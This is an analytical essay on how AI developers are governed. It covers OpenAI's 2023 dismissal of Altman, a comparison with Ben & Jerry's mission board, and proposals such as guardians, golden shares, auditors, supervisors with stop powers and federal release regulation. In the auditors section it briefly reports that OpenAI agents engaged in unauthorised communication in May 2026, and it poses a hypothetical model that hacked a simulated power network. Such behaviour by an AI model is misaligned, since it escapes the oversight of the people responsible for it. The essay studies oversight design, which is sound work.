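By Monday, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal. On November 22 the board agreed to Altman's return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

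The employees had money at stake too. The dismissal put a pending share sale in doubt, though it went ahead the following February at a valuation of $80 billion. Ignoring any new shares issued in between, an employee whose shares had been worth $1 million earlier in the year of the dismissal could expect about $2.8 million from the sale. But Microsoft's offer to hire the employees probably mattered just as much.

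### Two accounts of the dismissal

The former directors say they could not trust what Altman told them. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Altman had also clashed with her over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the three outside directors, in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of his evidence came from Murati.

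Gioino reports that former directors testified at the 2026 trial that Altman had misled them. The verdict did not settle whether he had.

In *Reflections*, a January 2025 blog post, Altman called the episode a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, himself included, and said he wished he had done some things differently. He also described the shock of being fired without warning on a video call.

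OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence.

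Both sides agree that trust had broken down but disagree about who was to blame. The link to safety is indirect. A board that relies on the chief executive for information about safety cannot supervise safety if it does not believe him, even if it has no concerns about any particular product.

The directors had several reasons to expect trouble:

- **A shrunken board.** Three directors had left earlier in 2023, and the remaining six had not agreed on replacements.
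- **Poor information.** The board had found out about ChatGPT's release only afterwards, a year before it dismissed Altman.
- **Money at stake.** Employees held valuable shares, and investors were ready to buy them.
- **A partner with an alternative.** Microsoft had the money and computing power to employ Altman's team elsewhere.

The WilmerHale review found that the directors did not expect the dismissal to destabilise the company. They may have kept their plan secret so that Altman could not organise against it. But because of the secrecy, nobody outside the board was ready to defend the decision, and within three days the successor the directors had chosen was demanding Altman's return.

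### What each board lacked

The two boards had almost opposite strengths.

| | Ben & Jerry's in 2021 | OpenAI in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power over the disputed decision | Shared with Unilever | Complete |
| Who could remove the directors | The independent directors, until Magnum changed the eligibility rules | The directors themselves |
| Who defeated the decision | Unilever, which controlled the business | Employees and Microsoft, who could rebuild it elsewhere |
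| How long the directors stayed afterwards | More than four years | Five days, except for D'Angelo |

Ben & Jerry's directors had secure seats, which prolonged their conflict with Unilever but did not give them the means to win it. They could sue and embarrass Unilever, but they could not run or close an ice cream business in Israel. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman without anyone's permission, but they still depended on several hundred employees continuing to work there.

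A mission guardian's power is therefore more reliable when it requires little cooperation. A board needs a willing successor and a staff who will follow her to replace a chief executive, but to stop a release it mainly needs employees not to publish the model against its orders, and any who did would risk dismissal and lawsuits. Employees could still resign in protest, but most would probably accept a delayed product more easily than the loss of a leader they admired. The chair of the OpenAI committee that has twice asked for a model to be delayed says it met no resistance, perhaps partly for this reason.

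### When guardians do too much

Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little. Founders, employees and investors all press for growth, and guardians gain nothing by resisting. Fried and Reiter quote the legal scholars Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, who call the influence of such directors "largely symbolic".

Fried and Reiter accept this danger but argue that guardians can also do too much. A company can pay managers according to profit, but it has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity for rewarding guardians. If investors also cannot replace the guardians, nobody can correct them when they misjudge what the mission requires. The guardians may then harm both investors and the mission with a single decision.

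Fried and Reiter call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", and they believe it has happened twice. Unilever bore the cost of a boycott that ended with Zinger in a stronger position. OpenAI's investors nearly lost everything when the board tried to remove Altman, who ended up still in charge. Most of the directors who had tried to check him were gone, and Sutskever and Murati later left to start competing companies. Fried told Gioino that he was judging the result, not calling the directors bad people or even saying that they had done the wrong thing.

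Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the risk, because the Foundation's board still elects its own members and investors still cannot replace them. They doubt that the current directors will provoke another crisis soon, because holding OpenAI back would protect the public less now that rivals have caught up, and its engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. They worry instead about the directors' successors, because nobody in 2000 expected Ben & Jerry's board to start a public fight over Israel two decades later. Fried also told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to relax their terms because investors disliked the structure.

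Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's design as it stood in May 2026 because its failsafe, which they call a "kill switch", let shareholders overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They expected it to work mostly as a threat, because trustees who wanted to keep their positions would avoid decisions that most investors strongly opposed. They also thought investors would hesitate to use it when humanity was really in danger, for fear of public criticism or government intervention.

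Anthropic's old charter also limited the Trust in another way. Some matters, listed in an unpublished agreement with investors, could require the votes of at least 61% of the directors or the consent of the director elected by preferred shareholders. The Trust's four directors made up only 57% of a board of seven, so they might have been able to block certain major decisions but not make them alone.

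Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the kill switch, which makes trustees less likely to do too much, also makes them more likely to do too little. They also warn regulators not to count on companies to install strong guardians voluntarily. If only one or two developers had them, the public would benefit little, because competitors would pursue whatever profitable projects those developers gave up.

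### Does the argument hold?

Two failures show that the danger exists, but they are little evidence of how common it is. Even if only four in ten such arrangements broke down, two chosen at random would both fail 16% of the time. Fried and Reiter count only three companies and describe the third, Anthropic, as having partly protected guardians. They acknowledge that guardians might work well elsewhere for a long time. Ben & Jerry's itself went 21 years without an open conflict.

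The sample is small partly because of how Fried and Reiter define it. They leave out Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which have mission-minded controllers but no outside investors. They also leave out the foundation-owned companies Hershey and Novo Nordisk because, they argue, those foundations need profits to pay for their charitable work and so rarely disagree with investors. This distinction is fair and weakens these companies as counterexamples. But the OpenAI Foundation also pays for grants with its shares, so it differs from Novo Nordisk's foundation only in degree. Fried and Reiter expect this financial interest to make OpenAI's directors less willing to give up profit.

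It is also debatable whether each case was a double failure. Ben & Jerry's directors failed to end sales in the occupied territory, but they won promises of at least $25 million for causes they supported. Fried and Reiter count that money among the costs to Unilever, but for the directors it was a partial success, at least if Unilever paid. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

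At OpenAI, the dismissal put investors at risk but did them no obvious lasting harm, since the company is now worth many times more. The damage to safety is plausible but difficult to prove. Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway, as Anthropic's founders did in 2020 without a boardroom crisis, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the directors had kept quiet about a chief executive they did not trust.

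Toner and McCauley, two of the former directors, drew a different lesson. In a 2024 essay in *The Economist*, they concluded that a company's own governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and they called for government regulation. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined OpenAI's board when Altman returned, rejected their claims in a reply in the same magazine and cited the WilmerHale review. On Toner and McCauley's reading, the board was too weak to do its job. Fried and Reiter would answer that a board can be both reckless and weak, and that description fits the two cases better than either word alone.

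A kill switch might not have prevented either crisis. Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's, so a rule that let a supermajority of shareholders dismiss the guardians would have let Unilever dismiss them by itself. The founders would have had little reason to ask for a board that Unilever could dismiss. At OpenAI, the threat of dismissal would have worked only on directors who cared about keeping their seats, and at least one director was prepared to see the company destroyed. A formal vote might have shortened the crisis but would probably have produced the same result.

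Magnum's bylaw changes suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors were never as secure as Fried and Reiter's label "fully insulated" implies. Fried and Reiter reply in a footnote that the changes were under legal challenge and that for more than four years everyone, including Unilever, had acted as if the directors were unaccountable. That answers the point about the directors' behaviour, but an owner willing to fight in court could have tried to replace the directors at any time.

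Anthropic's listing changed the kill switch. If thezvi is right that the founders and employees now hold it, it no longer protects outside investors from the trustees as Fried and Reiter described. It might still discourage the trustees from doing too much, because they would fear the staff instead of the shareholders.

Fried told Gioino that other companies might copy Anthropic's structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years. Fried and Reiter expect any company that installs guardians in future to include a kill switch. Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Murati gave their new companies a guardian. This is weak evidence against guardians, since very few start-ups have ever had one, but both founders had seen first-hand how such a board could fail.

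## Proposals for AI developers

The directors of OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's had legal powers they could not use effectively. Some reformers would give directors like these better information and more independence. Others would give employees, the public or the state a role in the company, add outside auditors, or rely on the law instead. Several of these proposals include a power but don't specify the votes needed to use it.

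### Guardians with their own staff and lawyers

Not For Private Gain, which represents the nonprofits Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked OpenAI in September 2026 to strengthen the Foundation without changing anyone's votes. It wants the Foundation to have an independent chief executive who understands safety oversight as well as grants. It also wants OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

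If executives claimed that a decision was not a "safety and security" issue and so fell outside the safety committee's authority, the committee would need advice from lawyers who do not work for those executives. For the same reason, the group wants OpenAI to publish the board resolution that defines the committee's role.

The attorneys general could enforce OpenAI's agreement to give the Foundation the resources it reasonably needs. They have less basis for demanding fully separate boards, since OpenAI promised only two directors who serve only the Foundation.

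In June 2026 Variant proposed a stronger guardian with its own share class and the power to veto a sale of the company or the release of a model past a defined risk threshold. Variant wants the charter to set a test that a court could apply, because no court could tell whether a company had failed to "advance human well-being". Variant does not say how many of the guardian's members must agree to use the veto.

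A charter clause can also fail because it has a loophole. The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, had a clause requiring a two-thirds vote for some changes. In 2024 a Delaware court let it move its incorporation to Nevada by a simple majority vote because the clause did not mention reincorporation. Many companies have no such clause to protect their mission. Variant cites a study by the legal scholar Jens Dammann, who found that only four of the 19 PBCs listed in the United States required more than a simple majority to weaken theirs.

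Variant, itself an investor, admits that investors may refuse to finance a company they cannot control. It suggests limiting the veto to a short list of actions and adding stronger powers at later milestones, such as a funding round or a listing. The company would have to write those stages down early and make them hard to reverse. Anthropic's experience shows why, since its Trust gained board seats in stages and then apparently lost sole control of the deciding seat at the listing.

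### Seats for employees and the public

Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, a 2018 bill that never became law, would have had employees elect at least 40% of the directors of American companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. On a seven-seat board, that means at least three directors. Those three could vote on the choice of chief executive and on any model release that reached the board, but they would need a fourth vote to win.

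The main reason to doubt that employee directors would protect the mission is that staff with valuable shares may push for profit, a concern raised in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. A company could bar employee directors from owning its shares, but few senior researchers would want the job on those terms. The German evidence suggests that employee directors do not reduce investment, but it has little bearing on safety.

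Members of the public have no such stake, and choosing them by lottery would prevent executives from picking friendly ones. Citizens' assemblies already select members by lottery. According to *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025), the Netherlands has held one on climate policy and Ireland one on drug use. The paper also proposes a way to keep a panel representative when members drop out.

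Organisers recruit volunteers, who are rarely typical of the population, then draw a representative panel from them. Suppose 600 of 1,000 volunteers have a degree but only 40% of the population does. A panel of 50 needs 20 graduates and 30 non-graduates, so each graduate volunteer has a 3.3% chance of selection and each non-graduate has a 7.5% chance. Organisers try to keep these chances as equal as the targets allow.

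A panel like this could help write the rules that apply to every model, though it could not judge a new model's test results in a few days. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, wants the public to help draft the principles that govern how developers train their models. Anthropic tried something similar in 2023 with about 1,000 Americans. The participants' principles emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more than the company's own did. But the participants could not make Anthropic adopt them, and Abiri argues that this authority should belong to public institutions.

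Even a panel with binding power would need a way to combine its members' views. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes using social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, at every stage of AI development, and notes that existing work on democratic control mostly concerns governance on a larger scale. A simple design for a company would let the panel elect one director and require the board to respond publicly to the panel's recommendations. That director would have one vote in seven, so the panel's influence would depend mostly on publicity.

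### A veto or a stake for the state

A golden share lets a government veto certain company decisions, usually without owning much of the company. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. The share carries no equity but gives the government a veto over plant closures and other important decisions, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the administration objected, press reports said. The veto seems to have worked quickly, but officials used it to protect jobs, and a later administration could have other priorities.

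European governments kept similar rights in companies they had privatised. In 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled against French and Portuguese versions that left officials too much discretion. It accepted a Belgian version because officials had to meet strict deadlines and give reasons that a court could review. A golden share over model releases would need the same limits, or a government could use it to punish a developer it disliked.

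The US government has already held back models without owning any shares. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*). That month, the government also lifted export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models after negotiating with the company. A golden share would mainly replace this kind of pressure with a written right.

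Another proposal is public ownership, which could bring both votes and income if the stake were large enough. OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at its March 2026 valuation. Altman wants other developers to do the same, and he wants the income to go to the public, as Alaska does with its oil wealth. Ziady notes that the plan might need an act of Congress. A 5% stake would give the government a share of the profit but very little control.

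A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, payable in shares. His office announced it on June 18, 2026, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the tax would apply to companies with annual sales above $200 million, and describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The public fund holding the shares would have votes and board representation, according to Fortune (2026). The president would appoint the seven people who oversee the fund, with the Senate's consent, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*.

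A fund that owned half of a company's shares might still not have half the votes. Suppose Anthropic paid the tax by doubling its share count and giving the fund only Class A shares. The fund would own 50% of the company and about 64% of Class A, but it would have only about 32% of the votes on general shareholder matters, because the founders' Class F share would still carry 50.1%. The fund could not elect any director over the founders' objection unless the law overrode the charter.

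A public owner has a better reason to be cautious than a private one. In the delay example, the fund would receive $1.3 billion of the gain from immediate release, while the public it represents would bear most of the $9.6 billion of uncompensated harm. But the fund's overseers might prefer to pay dividends before an election. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* adds that a government with shares has a reason to rescue a failing developer with taxpayers' money, and that close ties could shield the developer from regulation.

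American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that government representatives on the boards of rival companies could coordinate the whole industry. The bill forbids them to coordinate competitive conduct, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the representatives share the same goals. Supporters could answer that the bill is meant to create a shared safety standard, since each developer fears slowing down alone. A narrower bill could let the representatives agree on safety tests but not on prices or products.

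R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* claims that government ownership of technology companies reliably produces stagnation and cronyism. "Reliably" is too strong for a veto limited to a few dangerous releases, but the warning applies well to a fund that owns half of every large developer. By contrast, Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues for full public ownership. Investors' strong demand for Anthropic's shares in November suggests that the condition in the title is far from met.

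### Auditors and evaluators

An internal audit team can tell a board about safety problems without going through the chief executive. Jonas Schuett argued for one in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). In the model he draws on, the teams that build the product manage its risks, specialist staff advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether both are doing their jobs. The auditors report to the board and can also receive complaints from whistleblowers, but they have no vote or veto. Schuett acknowledges that executives can capture them and that they may fail to recognise a bad practice.

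Outside evaluators are harder for executives to control. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised some of them permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. OpenAI began its pilot with four organisations in November.

Later in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI and Anthropic already have committees that deal with safety, so the auditor would probably be the more important change for them.

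Evaluators with full access can still only warn. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, compare them with bank supervisors, who do not depend on the bank for their pay and can escalate from a question to an order. They propose a supervisor inside each developer with similar independence:

- **Pay** would come from a fund to which all participating developers contribute.
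- **Objections** would go to a named executive, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step.
- **A power to stop** would cover very large training runs, releases of highly capable models, and AI agents working outside a closed test environment.

A contract would first give the supervisor these powers, and a law would later make them permanent. Each developer would also publish how long it took to build a model, how long independent reviewers took to check it, and which checks must finish before the next step. At OpenAI, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised communication in May 2026, but the company did not understand its significance until July. Recording such delays would show whether checking was falling behind development.

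If only one developer let an outsider stop its models, it could lose ground to rivals. For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask only that each developer publish who can stop a model and who can overrule them. This is a small burden, but it doesn't stop any model. People who have the power to stop a model may also fail to use it. The Swiss financial regulator, for example, worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. The proposal tries to address this by requiring developers to show that someone has used or tested the power to stop a model.

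### Relying on regulation and liability

Guardians, auditors and employee directors all work inside companies that can change their own rules. Weiss concludes that policymakers should not treat structures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's as a standard for other developers. He thinks the benefits depend on rare conditions, such as unusually competent guardians and a company that does not rely heavily on its investors. He advises regulators to look beyond a company's documents and ask who really controls it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also argues that people who take the dangers seriously should not rely on private arrangements to address them.

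In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed federal rules. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would strengthen CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The most important difference for releases is that Anthropic's version would let the government block or reverse a release that failed testing, while the evaluator in OpenAI's version could not.

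A federal power to block releases would bind every developer, so none would fall behind by being the only careful one. But regulators need agreed tests and people who can run them. The Institute for Security and Technology finds that OpenAI's plan describes the override of state laws in much more detail than its methods of measurement, and that most of the necessary system does not exist yet.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, shows how a law can also weaken a company's promises. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own published safety framework. To comply with the law, OpenAI published a document in May 2026 that is narrower than its Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain points out that the new document mostly covers models released outside the company and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outsiders' input. A developer can reduce its risk of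 fines under such a law by promising less. The fine is also tiny compared with the $2.6 billion gain from immediate release in the delay example.

Liability can influence a release only if executives expect to pay for the damage. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies, overseen by the government, certify developers that volunteer, in exchange for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This could produce standards faster than legislation. But developers might look for the most lenient certifier, so the government would have to be willing to shut down any that were too lenient. People harmed by misuse would also lose a possible source of compensation.

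### When management wants to release and safety staff object

Suppose executives plan to release a model in ten days. Safety staff report that the model broke into a simulated power company's network in one test. The executives think the test was faulty.

Under the policy Anthropic had in 2025, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversaw its safety policy, would decide on the release. They would tell the board and the Trust before going ahead, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The board could have intervened, but the safety staff had no veto. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The table shows who could stop the release under each reform, with estimated times.

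| Reform | Who could stop the release | How quickly | On what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian with its own staff and a veto | The guardian, by refusing approval | Within days | Original test results, which its own staff check |
| Three employee directors out of seven | Those three and one other director | As soon as the board can meet | Board papers and what colleagues tell them |
| Citizens' panel | Nobody, unless a binding rule it wrote earlier applies | At once under such a rule; otherwise too late | The evidence it had when it wrote the rule |
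| Golden share that covers releases | The official who holds it | Within hours or days | What the company and government testers report |
| Public fund with half the shares | Nobody, unless its directors can win a board vote | As soon as the board can meet | Board papers |
| Internal auditors or embedded evaluators | The board, after they warn it | Within days | Most of what employees can see |
| Supervisor with power to stop releases | The supervisor | The same day | Most of what employees can see |
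| Regulator that can block releases | The regulator, if the model fails a required test | Before release, if testing is compulsory | Results of the required tests |
| Liability alone | Nobody | Courts act only after harm, often years later | Evidence from the lawsuit |

The supervisor can act quickly and is well informed, but might stop a release because of a false alarm. A short stop is relatively cheap, though. If a six-month delay costs the company $3 billion, a ten-day delay to repeat the test costs about $160 million. If the staff are right, a mission board avoids a net loss of $7 billion by not releasing the model. The ten-day delay is therefore worth it if there is more than about a 2% chance that the staff are right and the repeated test confirms it.

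A designer could let one supervisor impose a ten-day stop and require the guardian or the board to approve anything longer. The safety staff would also need to be able to send their report directly to the supervisor. If it had to go through the chief executive first, the ten days before release could pass before anyone with the power to stop the release had read it.
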